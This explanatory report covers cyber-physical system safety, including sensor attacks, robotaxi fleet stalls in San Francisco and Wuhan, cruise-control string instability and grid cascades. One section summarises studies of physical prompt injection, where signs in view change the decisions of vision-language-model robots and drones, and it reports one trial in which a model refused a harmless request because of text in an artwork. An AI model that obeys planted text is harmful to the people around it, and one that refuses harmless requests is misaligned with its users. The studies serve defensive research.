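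Engineers can make such attacks harder by comparing sensors that work on different physical principles, since a signal that affects one may not affect the other. Sensors could also report how reliable each measurement seems, so that the software can check this. Some remedies are purely mechanical. For example, one accelerometer maker responded to the acoustic flaw by advising customers to mount their circuit boards differently.

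Safety also depends on how often the system checks its sensors. The National Academies note that systems often check sensor values for exceptional conditions only periodically, so an attacker at the site could cause irreversible damage between checks. Suppose a tank will be damaged if its pressure rises by 3 bar, and a fault or an attack raises it by 0.5 bar per second. The operators have six seconds to respond. If the system checks every ten seconds and the rise begins just after a check, the next check comes four seconds too late. Engineers have to work out the right interval from how fast the pressure can rise, which they can't learn by inspecting the software.

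### Signs that robots obey

Some newer robots decide what to do next using a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in both images and text. Such a robot can follow a spoken or typed request and read a label on a box, but it may also treat words that happen to be in view as instructions. The National Academies attribute this weakness, called prompt injection, to such models receiving data and commands through the same input, which breaks a basic rule of secure design.

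The HACMS quadcopter discards any radio command without valid credentials. A check like this would not block a sign on a wall, because the sign reaches a robot as part of an ordinary camera image, which is a legitimate input.

*CHAI* (2025) tested misleading signs on three AI agents, used for emergency drone landings, driving and target tracking. The signs changed the agents' decisions in up to 93% of attempts. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% in physical tests across the models it evaluated. These attacks worked in daylight, at dusk and at night, but less well from further away.

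Ignoring all text would not solve the problem, because robots sometimes need to obey signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two trials with a robot arm controlled by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In one, a user asked the arm to put a toy rabbit in a box, and the model ignored a handwritten warning that the paint was still wet. In the other, a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around", and the model refused a harmless request. Adding a filter that judged whether the text was relevant gave the right result in both trials, but two trials are too few to show how reliable the filter is.

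*CHAI* makes a similar point about roadworks, where driverless cars have struggled with workers who direct traffic using signs. It concludes that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task. Making that judgment is much harder than checking a password, and a rule about which programs may communicate can't capture it.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, looked at why some models resist better than others. They placed 20 different texts in view of a sorting robot, varying the layout of the scene and the wording of the user's command. The models almost never went wrong unless their written reasoning mentioned the note, but they often mentioned it without obeying it. Their vulnerability therefore depends on two things:

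P(misled) ≈ P(notices the text) × P(obeys it, once noticed).

Suppose one model detects 90% of misleading notes and follows 20% of those, while another detects 30% and follows 60% of those. Both follow 18% of misleading notes overall, but they need different fixes. If engineers raised the second model's detection rate to 90% and changed nothing else, it would follow 54% of the notes, so a robot that scores better at detecting notes could be less safe.

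These success rates mostly describe the model's decisions, and a robot's other safeguards may still prevent harm.

### Why advisers recommend resilience

PCAST thinks keeping attackers out is not enough, because trying to make a system completely invulnerable is futile. It also warns that strengthening a single component can backfire. After a failure, organisations usually reinforce the part that failed. People then trust that part more and make more things depend on it, so its next failure does more damage.

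In PCAST's example, which does not involve AI, the system that sends safety notices to US pilots failed in January 2023. About 9,000 flights were delayed because pilots could not take off without the notices. A more reliable system would fail less often, but a second way of delivering the notices would have let aircraft leave during the failure.

PCAST proposes setting limits in the form "no more than X people without a service for more than Y days". Suppose a water plant fails once every ten years and leaves 100,000 people without water for ten days. That averages 100,000 person-days of lost service a year. Better digital defences that halved the number of failures would cut the average to 50,000. Manual valves that restored the water after one day would cut it to 10,000. If the limit were three days, only the valves would meet it, because the limit applies to each failure, not the long-run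 average.

The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021, another case without AI, illustrates the case for both prevention and resilience. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, hit the company's billing systems. The pipeline still worked, but its operators halted 5,500 miles of it for four days. PCAST attributes this to fear and a poor understanding of how the whole system fitted together. Stronger digital defences might have kept the ransomware out. But if the operators had known they could safely run the pipeline without the billing system, they might have kept it running.

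The National Academies report *Cyber Hard Problems* identifies only two ways to assure resilience. Suppliers can guarantee that a system will meet a well-chosen specification, or engineers can accurately assess the risk of every component and interaction. Both require understanding the whole system, and modern systems are too complex to model completely. No existing measurement can predict or verify how secure a system is.

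According to the National Academies, HACMS-style isolation can protect a small system whose parts are well understood, but it does not fully protect a complex one, and developers seldom apply it strictly enough. Authentication can also fail across a whole fleet. If an attacker stole a manufacturer's signing key and used it to send a malicious update, every vehicle would accept the update as genuine.

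HACMS suggests that the demand for complete understanding is a little too strong. Its researchers did not know what code the red team would run in the camera partition, but the helicopter still flew safely because the partition kept that code from damaging other parts of the system. However, the helicopter could fly without its camera. If a driverless car confined its main vision network to a partition and then lost that network, it would need another way to see the road, even just to pull over.

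### How much of the risk hardening removes

Defenders of hardening can reply that attackers rarely need to manipulate a sensor, because ordinary digital weaknesses are easier to exploit. Research on cars supports them. Fisher and colleagues recount that by 2011 Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage had found four ways to replace a car's software without touching the car. Two relied on memory errors, which HACMS's methods are designed to prevent. In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely disabled the transmission of a Jeep on a highway, which led to the recall of 1.4 million vehicles. DARPA says that about 80% of the software flaws in a widely used public catalogue involve parsing, the step in which a program reads incoming data. Engineers can now build parsers and prove them correct.

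Digital attacks also spread more easily. An attacker usually has to be near a sensor to interfere with it, but a flaw in a car's software may let them attack every car of that model at once. HACMS concentrated on remote attacks for this reason, and PCAST agrees that widespread digital attacks are easier to carry out than widespread physical ones. Hardening would therefore reduce the risk of an attack on a whole fleet even if it did nothing for sensors.

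The National Academies reported in 2025 that errors in how people interact with computers are by far the dominant cause of security breaches. This fits the claim that attackers use ordinary routes, but it also limits how much verified code can help. If an operator gives away a password, the attacker's commands arrive with valid credentials, and even software that checks credentials correctly will accept the commands. Better-designed logins and alerts would help more with that problem than a proof of memory safety.

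Neither figure measures the share of infrastructure attacks that hardening would stop. DARPA's 80% refers to known flaws, including those nobody has used in an attack, and the National Academies' statement covers breaches of every kind, most of which probably have no physical effect. Hardening probably removes a large part of the risk, but the evidence does not support a precise number.

### Official advice on AI in industrial plants

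In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary advice for companies that run infrastructure. It covers AI in operational technology, the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes such as water treatment. Its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether a plant needs it, set up ways to govern and test it, and build in oversight and failsafes.

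The guidance treats hardening as necessary. Encryption, access control and auditing still apply to AI systems, which also bring new risks such as prompt injection. But it also tells operators to plan for the AI to fail by setting thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control, and by limiting how far AI can control equipment without a person involved. It says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

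CISA recommends testing in stages much like those for driverless cars, ending with the working plant. Operators should also compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. If an AI monitor checks a generator every hour and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, and the generator has one real fault a year, the operators would get about 88 false alarms for each real fault. They might well start ignoring the alarms.

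The advice also favours sending data out of the plant's control network to the AI, without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. An attacker who took over the AI would then have no direct route to the pumps and valves. But a false sensor reading would still reach the AI, and an operator who trusted the AI's mistaken recommendation could act on it. CISA therefore suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses. That works only if they stay in practice, and the guidance warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run the plant without it.

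## Why did robotaxi fleets stall together in San Francisco and Wuhan?

Many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 because of a power cut, not an attack. They waited at dark traffic lights for human advice, and some blocked buses, fire crews and an ambulance. Three months later, about 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan on a single evening. Stopping is usually a sensible fallback for one car in difficulty, but it can obstruct traffic across a city when a fleet does it at once.

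### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the two state agencies that regulate driverless taxis.

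Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. A car that cannot determine whether to go may request guidance from a remote employee, and it stays where it is until the answer comes. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published in the days after the blackout, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday and that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog.

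The city's transport agency set out what the emergency services had recorded in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). The two filings together give this timeline:

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo detects the first dark signals. For some hours its cars have no notable trouble with them. | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the substation find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. | SFMTA |
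| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo begins recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. | Waymo |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number, and answers slow down. | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way. It arrives 40 minutes late. | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew. Ten minutes later a dispatcher is still on hold. | SFMTA |
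| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the recall. | Waymo |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about Waymo cars. | SFMTA |

Waymo resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled, calling the figure a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later it disclosed 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by the SFCTA, the county transportation authority, misreported this as more than 1,500 stalled taxis, but Waymo had only 829 cars in the area. The same car could stop several times, and Waymo did not disclose in its filing how many different cars stopped.

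The figure also includes cars that ordinary congestion or other drivers had held up, so it overstates the number of long waits at dark signals. But even if every stop had lasted only two minutes, the cars would have stood still for 53 hours in total. In more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the other cars, about 64, though some had already parked out of the way of traffic.

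SFMTA identified 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo car blocked public transport in seven of the 42, in one case for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. SFMTA says its records miss many incidents because staff were too busy to write them down. It also says it cannot fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

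Waymo's filing does not mention the state of the mobile network. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith speculated that the power cut might have brought down wireless communications and left the cars unable to receive help. Waymo said the answers came late, which implies that many cars could still reach an assistant. Patchy coverage may have added to the delays, but no published data show whether it did.

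### How the backlog grows

Waymo has not published how many requests came in or how many its assistants could handle, so the numbers here are only an illustration. If r requests arrive each minute and the assistants can answer c, then after t minutes the number of cars waiting is

Q = (r − c)t,

and a car that joins the queue at that point waits Q/c minutes. Suppose 60 requests a minute arrive and the assistants can answer 40. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next one will wait 15 minutes. No assistant has worked slowly or made a mistake.

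The delay also outlasts the surge. If requests then fall to 30 a minute, the queue shrinks by only ten a minute and takes another hour to clear. This may partly explain why reports to the city peaked after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars returning to a depot also had to cross dark junctions, and some people may have reported a stuck car only after it had been there for a while.

A real queue levels off, because a waiting car does not make new requests. If each car asks for help after every ten minutes of driving, assistants who answer 40 requests a minute can keep 400 cars moving. With 300 cars on the road, hardly any car waits long. With 800, half are waiting at any moment, and each wait lasts ten minutes. Adding more cars would not increase the number moving.

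This threshold helps explain why Waymo had not seen the problem before. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked well in smaller outages. Those outages tested the checks in real traffic, but if the number of requests stayed below the assistants' capacity, the outages could not show what would happen above it.

Stationary cars can also make the queue worse by blocking one another, as Smith noticed some robotaxis doing in images of the blackout. Suppose an assistant tells one car to cross a junction, but a second Waymo car is waiting for advice on the far side and has left no room behind it. The first car cannot move until someone has dealt with the second. If assistants take requests in order of arrival, they may answer cars that cannot move long before they reach the car blocking them. Smith says he has seen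 poor systems for ranking and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, but he did not know whether Waymo's was one of them.

### The test that would have found it

Suppose engineers had tested one car at a dark traffic light on a test track. The car would recognise that the light was out, ask for confirmation, get an answer within seconds and drive on. It would pass every time, even if they repeated the test 7,000 times. The wait for confirmation depends on how many other cars are asking at the same moment, and this test includes no other cars.

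Such a test also might not show that a better neural network would fix the problem. A car that asks for help at one dark signal in five would pass, as would a car that asks at one in fifty, but in a blackout the first would send ten times as many requests to the same group of assistants.

A load test, which software companies routinely use on websites, could have revealed the backlog without putting any cars on the road. Waymo could have used earlier outages to measure how often a car asks for help at a dark signal and how long an assistant needs to answer. Engineers could then have used these figures to simulate hundreds of cars crossing a darkened part of the city, sent the resulting requests to the real assistance centre, and added cars until the delays became unacceptable. Even without this test, the arithmetic above would have given them a rough warning of the backlog.

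The load test would still leave out traffic. A car that waits five minutes at a junction causes congestion, which may lead other cars to request help. SFMTA has asked for a broader exercise, in which companies and emergency services rehearse a disaster on paper and, where a city requests it, on the road. It wants the requirements to increase with fleet size. Such a rehearsal could also have revealed the problem with the hotline, which no simulation of the cars would include.

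Neither test would have caught every problem. One car blocked the firefighters at 2:20 p.m., well before the surge in requests, so a shortage of assistants probably does not explain the blockage.

The blackout therefore only weakly supports the claim that such systems are too complex to test. Engineers could have predicted this interaction, and SFMTA points out that everyone knows large power failures and earthquakes will happen. The engineers needed to test the fleet and its staff as one system, as well as testing the car.

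### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports of Apollo Go cars blocking the road at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes some cars stopped in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads with their hazard lights flashing. Much less is known about what caused the Wuhan stall than about what caused the one in San Francisco.

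The police statement preliminarily attributed the stoppage to a "system failure". That could mean a fault in the cars, in Baidu's servers or in the connection between them. The statement also said that passengers had got out safely and nobody was injured. According to Reuters, the figure of at least 100 cars comes from a traffic officer in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet.

数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a press article marking a hundred days since the Wuhan stoppage, reports that 80 to 100 cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. This triggered a "minimal-risk" strategy, and the cars stopped where they were. The article also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger who was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. It states all this as fact but gives no source for the cause.

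Other accounts also suggest a network failure. Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that one car played a recorded message about a "network issue" after about half an hour. It also quotes Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, who thought a communication breakdown was the more likely explanation. In 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a passenger recalls seeing a message on a screen that the driving system had a fault and staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button, and an employee answered within seconds and blamed a network fault.

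That call suggests that the public mobile network was at least partly working, in which case the fault was probably in Baidu's own servers or the connection to them. But one passenger's call is weak evidence. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that the system repeatedly cut off another passenger's emergency calls, and that it took more than 20 attempts to reach customer service by phone.

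By September 2026, Baidu had not disclosed what caused the Wuhan stoppage or what it had changed, according to 金融科技日报. City officials had said in April that they would publish the results of their investigation. Apollo Go suspended service throughout Wuhan the day after the stoppage and returned to three districts in August. Nobody outside the company and the investigation can tell whether its cars would now behave differently if the same thing happened again.

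If the press account is right, the cars in Wuhan stalled together because they all lost their connection at about the same time and responded in the same way. This mechanism was simpler than the one in San Francisco because it didn't require a queue to build up. Testing one car would again have been misleading, because engineers could disconnect it on a track, watch it stop with its hazard lights on, and record a pass. To see the danger, they would have to disconnect a whole simulated fleet and measure the effect on traffic.

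### Safe for one car, harmful for a fleet

San Francisco had another mass stoppage on 4 July 2026, with different triggers. More than 100,000 people came to the north of the city for a fireworks display, and dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic as the crowds left. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed, but KQED's *SF Supervisor to Launch Inquiry on Waymo's July Fourth Traffic Meltdown* (2026) reports that Waymo declined to say how many. Many people in the area lost mobile service, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), though it is not clear whether the cars did too. Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote in a letter that stationary driverless cars had ended up "bringing traffic to a standstill" (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). But the cars were not the only cause: SFMTA admitted that the city's transport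 system could not handle the crowd, and a city supervisor who wants to keep Waymo off the streets during major events called the cars one part of a "stew of bad things" (Barmann, 2026, *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF*). Waymo's repairs after the December blackout dealt with dark traffic lights, so they would not have helped much here.

One stopped car does little harm on most city streets, because other drivers can go around it or take another route. Suppose an ambulance has to pass ten junctions. If one junction in 500 is blocked, the ambulance has a 98% chance of finding all ten clear. If one in ten is blocked, the chance falls to 35%, and a detour is likely to run into another blocked junction. The harm depends on how many cars stop and how close together they are, even though each stop avoids the same risk of a collision as it would if only one car had stopped.

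Safety engineers usually judge a fallback by the risk to the car's passengers and the people around it. A car that can't tell whether it can cross safely reduces that risk by waiting. But this calculation has two problems that the car's sensors can't detect: it leaves out the delay to an ambulance three streets away, and it relies on help arriving soon, which is least likely when many cars need it.

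Even a single stopped car is dangerous in the fast lane of an elevated road, so stopping is a sound fallback only in the right place. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard vocabulary should set a minimum for what counts as a safe state. On the usual scale of automation, a level 4 car must be able to reach such a state without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith suggests that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver would not.

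A car that crosses a junction where the traffic lights are out without asking for confirmation may misjudge a driver who does not take turns. The confirmation check exists to prevent such mistakes, and whether it is worth the delay depends on how often assistants overrule what the car would have done. Removing the check could be dangerous if they overrule one request in ten, but if they overrule only one in 10,000, it mostly adds delay. Waymo's filing does not include this figure.

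### Too few assistants, or the wrong design?

Philip Koopman sees these events mainly as failures to prepare for many cars needing help at the same time. After the July gridlock, he told ABC7 San Francisco that Waymo had only a few dozen remote assistants, too few to free 100 cars if they all got stuck at once. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that, after the earlier blackout, he said regulators should demand proof that a company could cope with an earthquake. On this reading, the cars may be good enough, but the company lacked the staff, plans and procedures for the size of its fleet.

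According to KQED, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or roughly one for every 43 cars. That could be more than enough on a normal day, when few cars need help, but far too few in a blackout. Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, said at the hearing that the company could add assistants as demand rose. On 20 December, however, Waymo suspended its service about an hour after the surge in demand began.

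Smith puts more weight on how the cars and the assistance system work. A company that treats each car as an independent unit has no good way to clear a junction where several of its cars are blocking one another. In a blackout, its assistants may also have to answer the same question repeatedly. If 20 Waymo cars reach a dark junction in an hour and each requests confirmation that the light is out, the assistants must handle 20 requests even though they knew the answer after the first.

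Waymo blamed the scale of the outage and a cautious procedure that the fleet had outgrown. It told the regulator that the cars had handled the great majority of dark signals correctly, and that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rule-making. The 7,000 crossings support the first claim. The second is harder to accept after an ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes, even though crash figures would not include that delay.

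Waymo's repairs fit Smith's diagnosis better than its own account does. The company can now mark a whole region as without power, and Jain said that cars with this information no longer need to ask for help at dark traffic lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo has also set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark lights. Both measures use information about the fleet that no single car has.

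Such a change can achieve more than hiring. In the earlier example, the company would need twice as many assistants to keep 800 cars moving, but the original staff could keep 4,000 moving if the cars asked for help a tenth as often. Koopman's concern still applies to problems that nobody has programmed the cars to handle, as the July gridlock showed, because dark traffic signals did not cause it.

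More assistants would not have helped in Wuhan if the cars had lost contact with them. A draft Chinese standard would require cars that lose contact to reach a safe stop on their own (王, 2026, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*). Waymo's new blackout message also works only if it reaches the cars. An earthquake could knock out the traffic lights and the mobile network together, so the cars would meet hundreds of dark junctions without the message or any way to ask for help.

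## How do failures spread between connected systems?

The driverless taxis in San Francisco stalled together because they relied on the same remote assistants, and those in Wuhan probably did so because they relied on the same servers. But machines that share no software, staff or data link can still disturb one another by acting on the same road or power grid. Securing their networks does not remove that connection, and engineers can easily miss it if they test the machines one at a time.

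### A line of cars that each pass

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car a set time behind the car in front. Suppose that time is one second, and the car in front slows by 2 metres per second. At the lower speed, the follower can safely drive 2 metres closer. If the follower slows by the same amount but 1.5 seconds late, the gap shrinks by 3 metres, and the follower has to drive slower than the leader for a while to recover the extra metre. The third car then has to respond to a larger slowdown than the second car did.

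Engineers call the ratio between the follower's change in speed and the leader's the gain. If every car has a gain of g, a slowdown of size A at the front becomes

A × gⁿ

at the nth car behind. With a gain of 1.15, the slowdown grows about fourfold over ten cars (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05), so 2 metres per second at the front becomes 8 at the back. With a gain of 0.95, it shrinks to 1.2. A line of cars that amplifies disturbances is "string unstable". In a test with one leader and one follower, a car with a gain of 1.15 would slow by 2.3 metres per second instead of 2, return to the correct gap and pass.

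Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. They drove each car behind a leader that changed speed on a schedule, and fitted a formula to the car's response. All seven were string unstable, meaning that a change in speed can grow as it passes back through a line of such cars. This was true at both the closest and the widest following distance a driver could choose.

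They then put seven identical cars in a line behind a leader travelling at 50 mph. When the leader slowed by 6 mph, each car braked harder than the one ahead, and the last slowed by 25 mph. That took it below the minimum speed for its cruise control, which switched off and left the driver in charge. On average, each car's drop in speed was about 1.23 times that of the car ahead. At that rate, the first follower would have slowed by only about 7.4 mph.

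The tests with two cars did contain the warning, for anyone who looked for it. Leaving out a sensor delay that makes matters worse, the fitted formula is

acceleration = k₁(s − η − Tv) + k₂Δv,

where s is the gap, η the gap at standstill, T the chosen time gap, v the car's speed and Δv the difference in speed from the car ahead. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to an incorrect gap and to a difference in speed. A little algebra shows that a line of such cars amplifies no disturbance if k₁T² + 2k₂T is at least 2. The values fitted to the seven models give between 0.30 and 0.89.

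Engineers can therefore predict this system-level failure from a component test if they measure the gain as well as whether the gap is safe. However, a simulation of the same line of cars underestimated the slowdown. In the simulation, the last car slowed only to about 33 mph, and its cruise control would have stayed on.

Human drivers also create traffic jams without an obvious cause, so string instability does not necessarily make these systems worse than people. Gunter and colleagues did not compare the two, but they acknowledge that cruise control may amplify disturbances less than human drivers do. They also cite an experiment in which a single automated car removed the stop-and-go waves from traffic driving in a circle.

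### When the controller has learned to drive

The cruise controls in that experiment were conventional, not learned from data. In the formula above, doubling the leader's slowdown doubles the follower's response, so a gentle test also predicts the response to a harder slowdown, at least until the brakes reach their limit. That prediction can fail for a neural network, because its gain may depend on the size of the disturbance.

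In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated a line of cars, some driven by humans and others by a learned controller. They made the speed rise and fall once every 15 seconds. When the disturbance was 4 metres per second, the largest gain between neighbouring cars was 1.001, which would add only about 1% over ten cars. When it was 7 metres per second, the largest gain was 4.6. An engineer who ran only the smaller test would have seen almost no sign of this amplification.

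Developers can train this fault out. Zhou and colleagues also trained a controller together with a mathematical check on how disturbances spread, and the controller's gain stayed at 0.993 in both tests. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) reports a learned model that was string unstable at every steady speed. After its developers made stability part of the training goal, it was stable at all of them, with little loss of accuracy. Developers have to train for stability explicitly, because a network can follow the car ahead well without it.

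Evidence from automated cars on real roads is less direct. Lyu, Guo and Roncoli (2026), in *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*, fitted a standard car-following formula to millions of short recordings of human-driven and automated cars. In most of the conditions tested, automated cars were more prone than human-driven ones to amplify slow changes in the speed of the car ahead, and the effect built up when automated cars drove in clusters. For example, if ten cars in a row each amplified a change in speed by 5%, the change would grow by 63%. If five such cars alternated with five that each reduced the change by 5%, its size would stay almost the same.

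Each recording lasted four seconds, too short to contain a full wave of the kind Zhou and colleagues simulated. Lyu and colleagues therefore inferred the amplification from their fitted formulas and did not observe it on the road. Their automated group also included cars from a collection of cruise-control recordings, so the result is not specific to learned controllers. They also found that automated cars increased the amount of traffic the road could carry at medium and high speeds.

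### Two networks that need each other

Cars in a line affect only the cars behind them. Power stations and the computers that control them can affect each other in both directions, because the computers need electricity and the stations need instructions. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, built a simple model of this. It has two networks, A and B, each with the same number of nodes and with links placed at random. Every node in A depends on one partner in B, and the partner depends on it in return. A failure then spreads as follows:

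1. A random share of the nodes in A fails, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. Network A breaks into clusters. Only the largest keeps working, so every node outside it fails, along with its partner in B.
3. Those losses break up B, where again only the largest cluster survives. The nodes outside it take down their partners in A.
4. The process repeats until a round causes no new failures.

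The final result follows from a short equation. Let p be the share of nodes that survive the initial failure, k the average number of links per node, and S the share still working at the end. The chance that a node has no link to the working cluster is e^(−kS). In a single network, a node works if it survived the initial failure and has at least one such link:

S = p(1 − e^(−kS)).

In a coupled pair, the node's partner also needs a link to the working cluster in its own network, so the condition applies twice:

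S = p(1 − e^(−kS))².

A single network breaks up completely when p falls below 1/k. A coupled pair does so when p falls below about 2.455/k. With four links per node, the single network survives until about 75% of its nodes are gone, but the pair collapses at about 39%. Solving the two equations for k = 4 gives the share of nodes still working:

| Nodes removed at the start | Single network | Coupled pair |
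|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 35% | 59% | 46% |
| 40% | 53% | 0% |
| 70% | 9% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually towards zero, but the pair collapses suddenly, with about 31% of its nodes still working just before the threshold and none just after it. Someone who tested the pair by removing 20% and then 35% of its nodes would see a moderate decline and no sign that removing 40% would leave none working.

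Some networks have a few hubs with a great many links, which makes them robust to random failures. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that these hubs become a weakness when two networks are coupled, because a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail with it.

### Does coupling make real grids weaker?

When a power line fails, its current shifts to every parallel route, so the next line to overload may be hundreds of miles away. Failures in the simple model do not spread this way. In *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*, Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2017) compared that model with simulations that calculate these flows. They used a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links, joined a varying share of the nodes to a communication network, and made random nodes fail. A control centre could then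 reduce generation or demand to relieve overloaded lines, but only at places it could still communicate with.

They tried three versions of the coupling. In the "ideal" version, communication nodes have reliable batteries and keep working when the local power fails. In the "intermediate" version, the chance that a communication node fails equals the share of local demand that has lost power. In both of these versions, more coupling made the grid more likely to keep serving at least half of its demand. More coupling made the grid weaker only in the "vulnerable" version, where a failed communication node immediately shuts down the generators and customers at the same location.

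The disagreement therefore stems mainly from two assumptions. The first is about whether equipment stops when it loses its control signal or keeps running without supervision. Korkali and colleagues say that power equipment normally keeps running, and that most communication nodes in grid control networks have batteries. The second is about whether the communication network does anything useful. Buldyrev and colleagues gave it no way to stop a cascade, so adding connections in their model could only do harm.

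The Italian blackout of 2003 offers some support for Korkali and colleagues. Communication failures reportedly slowed the recovery, which is different from spreading the blackout to new areas. But their model also makes the optimistic assumptions that the control centre always picks the best available action and that no faulty program or intruder sends a wrong command through the same connections. A grid that relies on an AI controller would benefit from the coupling only to the extent that the controller's commands were good.

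Two connected power grids may be least prone to large cascades when they have an intermediate number of connections. In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011), a few connections between two grids cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70%, because its neighbour could absorb some of the extra load. Beyond a certain number of connections, the harm from the neighbour's own overloads outweighed the benefit of its spare capacity.

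Engineers can also keep the benefits of coupling while removing some of the dependence. An earlier version of Korkali and colleagues' paper, *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014), suggests batteries for traffic signals on important roads. With such batteries in San Francisco, Waymo's cars would have had fewer junctions with dark signals to ask about.

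### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a chain of failures lasting less than a minute and a half cut off electricity to more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation from the association of European grid operators, describes a combination of factors in which the main problem was high voltage. The report does not list hacking among the causes, and AI did not cause the blackout.

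Equipment on an alternating-current grid exchanges reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. Absorbing it keeps the voltage down. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output. A plant that absorbed 20 units while producing 100 megawatts would absorb only 10 units at 50 megawatts, whatever the voltage. Any drop in output therefore pushed the voltage up. Power plants also disconnect to protect their equipment when the voltage gets too high. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the others.

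ENTSO-E's briefing and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the 472-page final report, give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power flows oscillate twice. Operators calm them by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage. |
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units by 208 MW. Net demand on local grids rises by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar systems disconnect. |
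| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnect, removing 928 MW. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid. |
| 12:33:24 | The last connection to France fails. |

Some of the equipment would have failed a proper component test. Investigators found plants whose protection disconnected them at a lower voltage than the rules allowed, and several large conventional generators did less to control the voltage than they should have.

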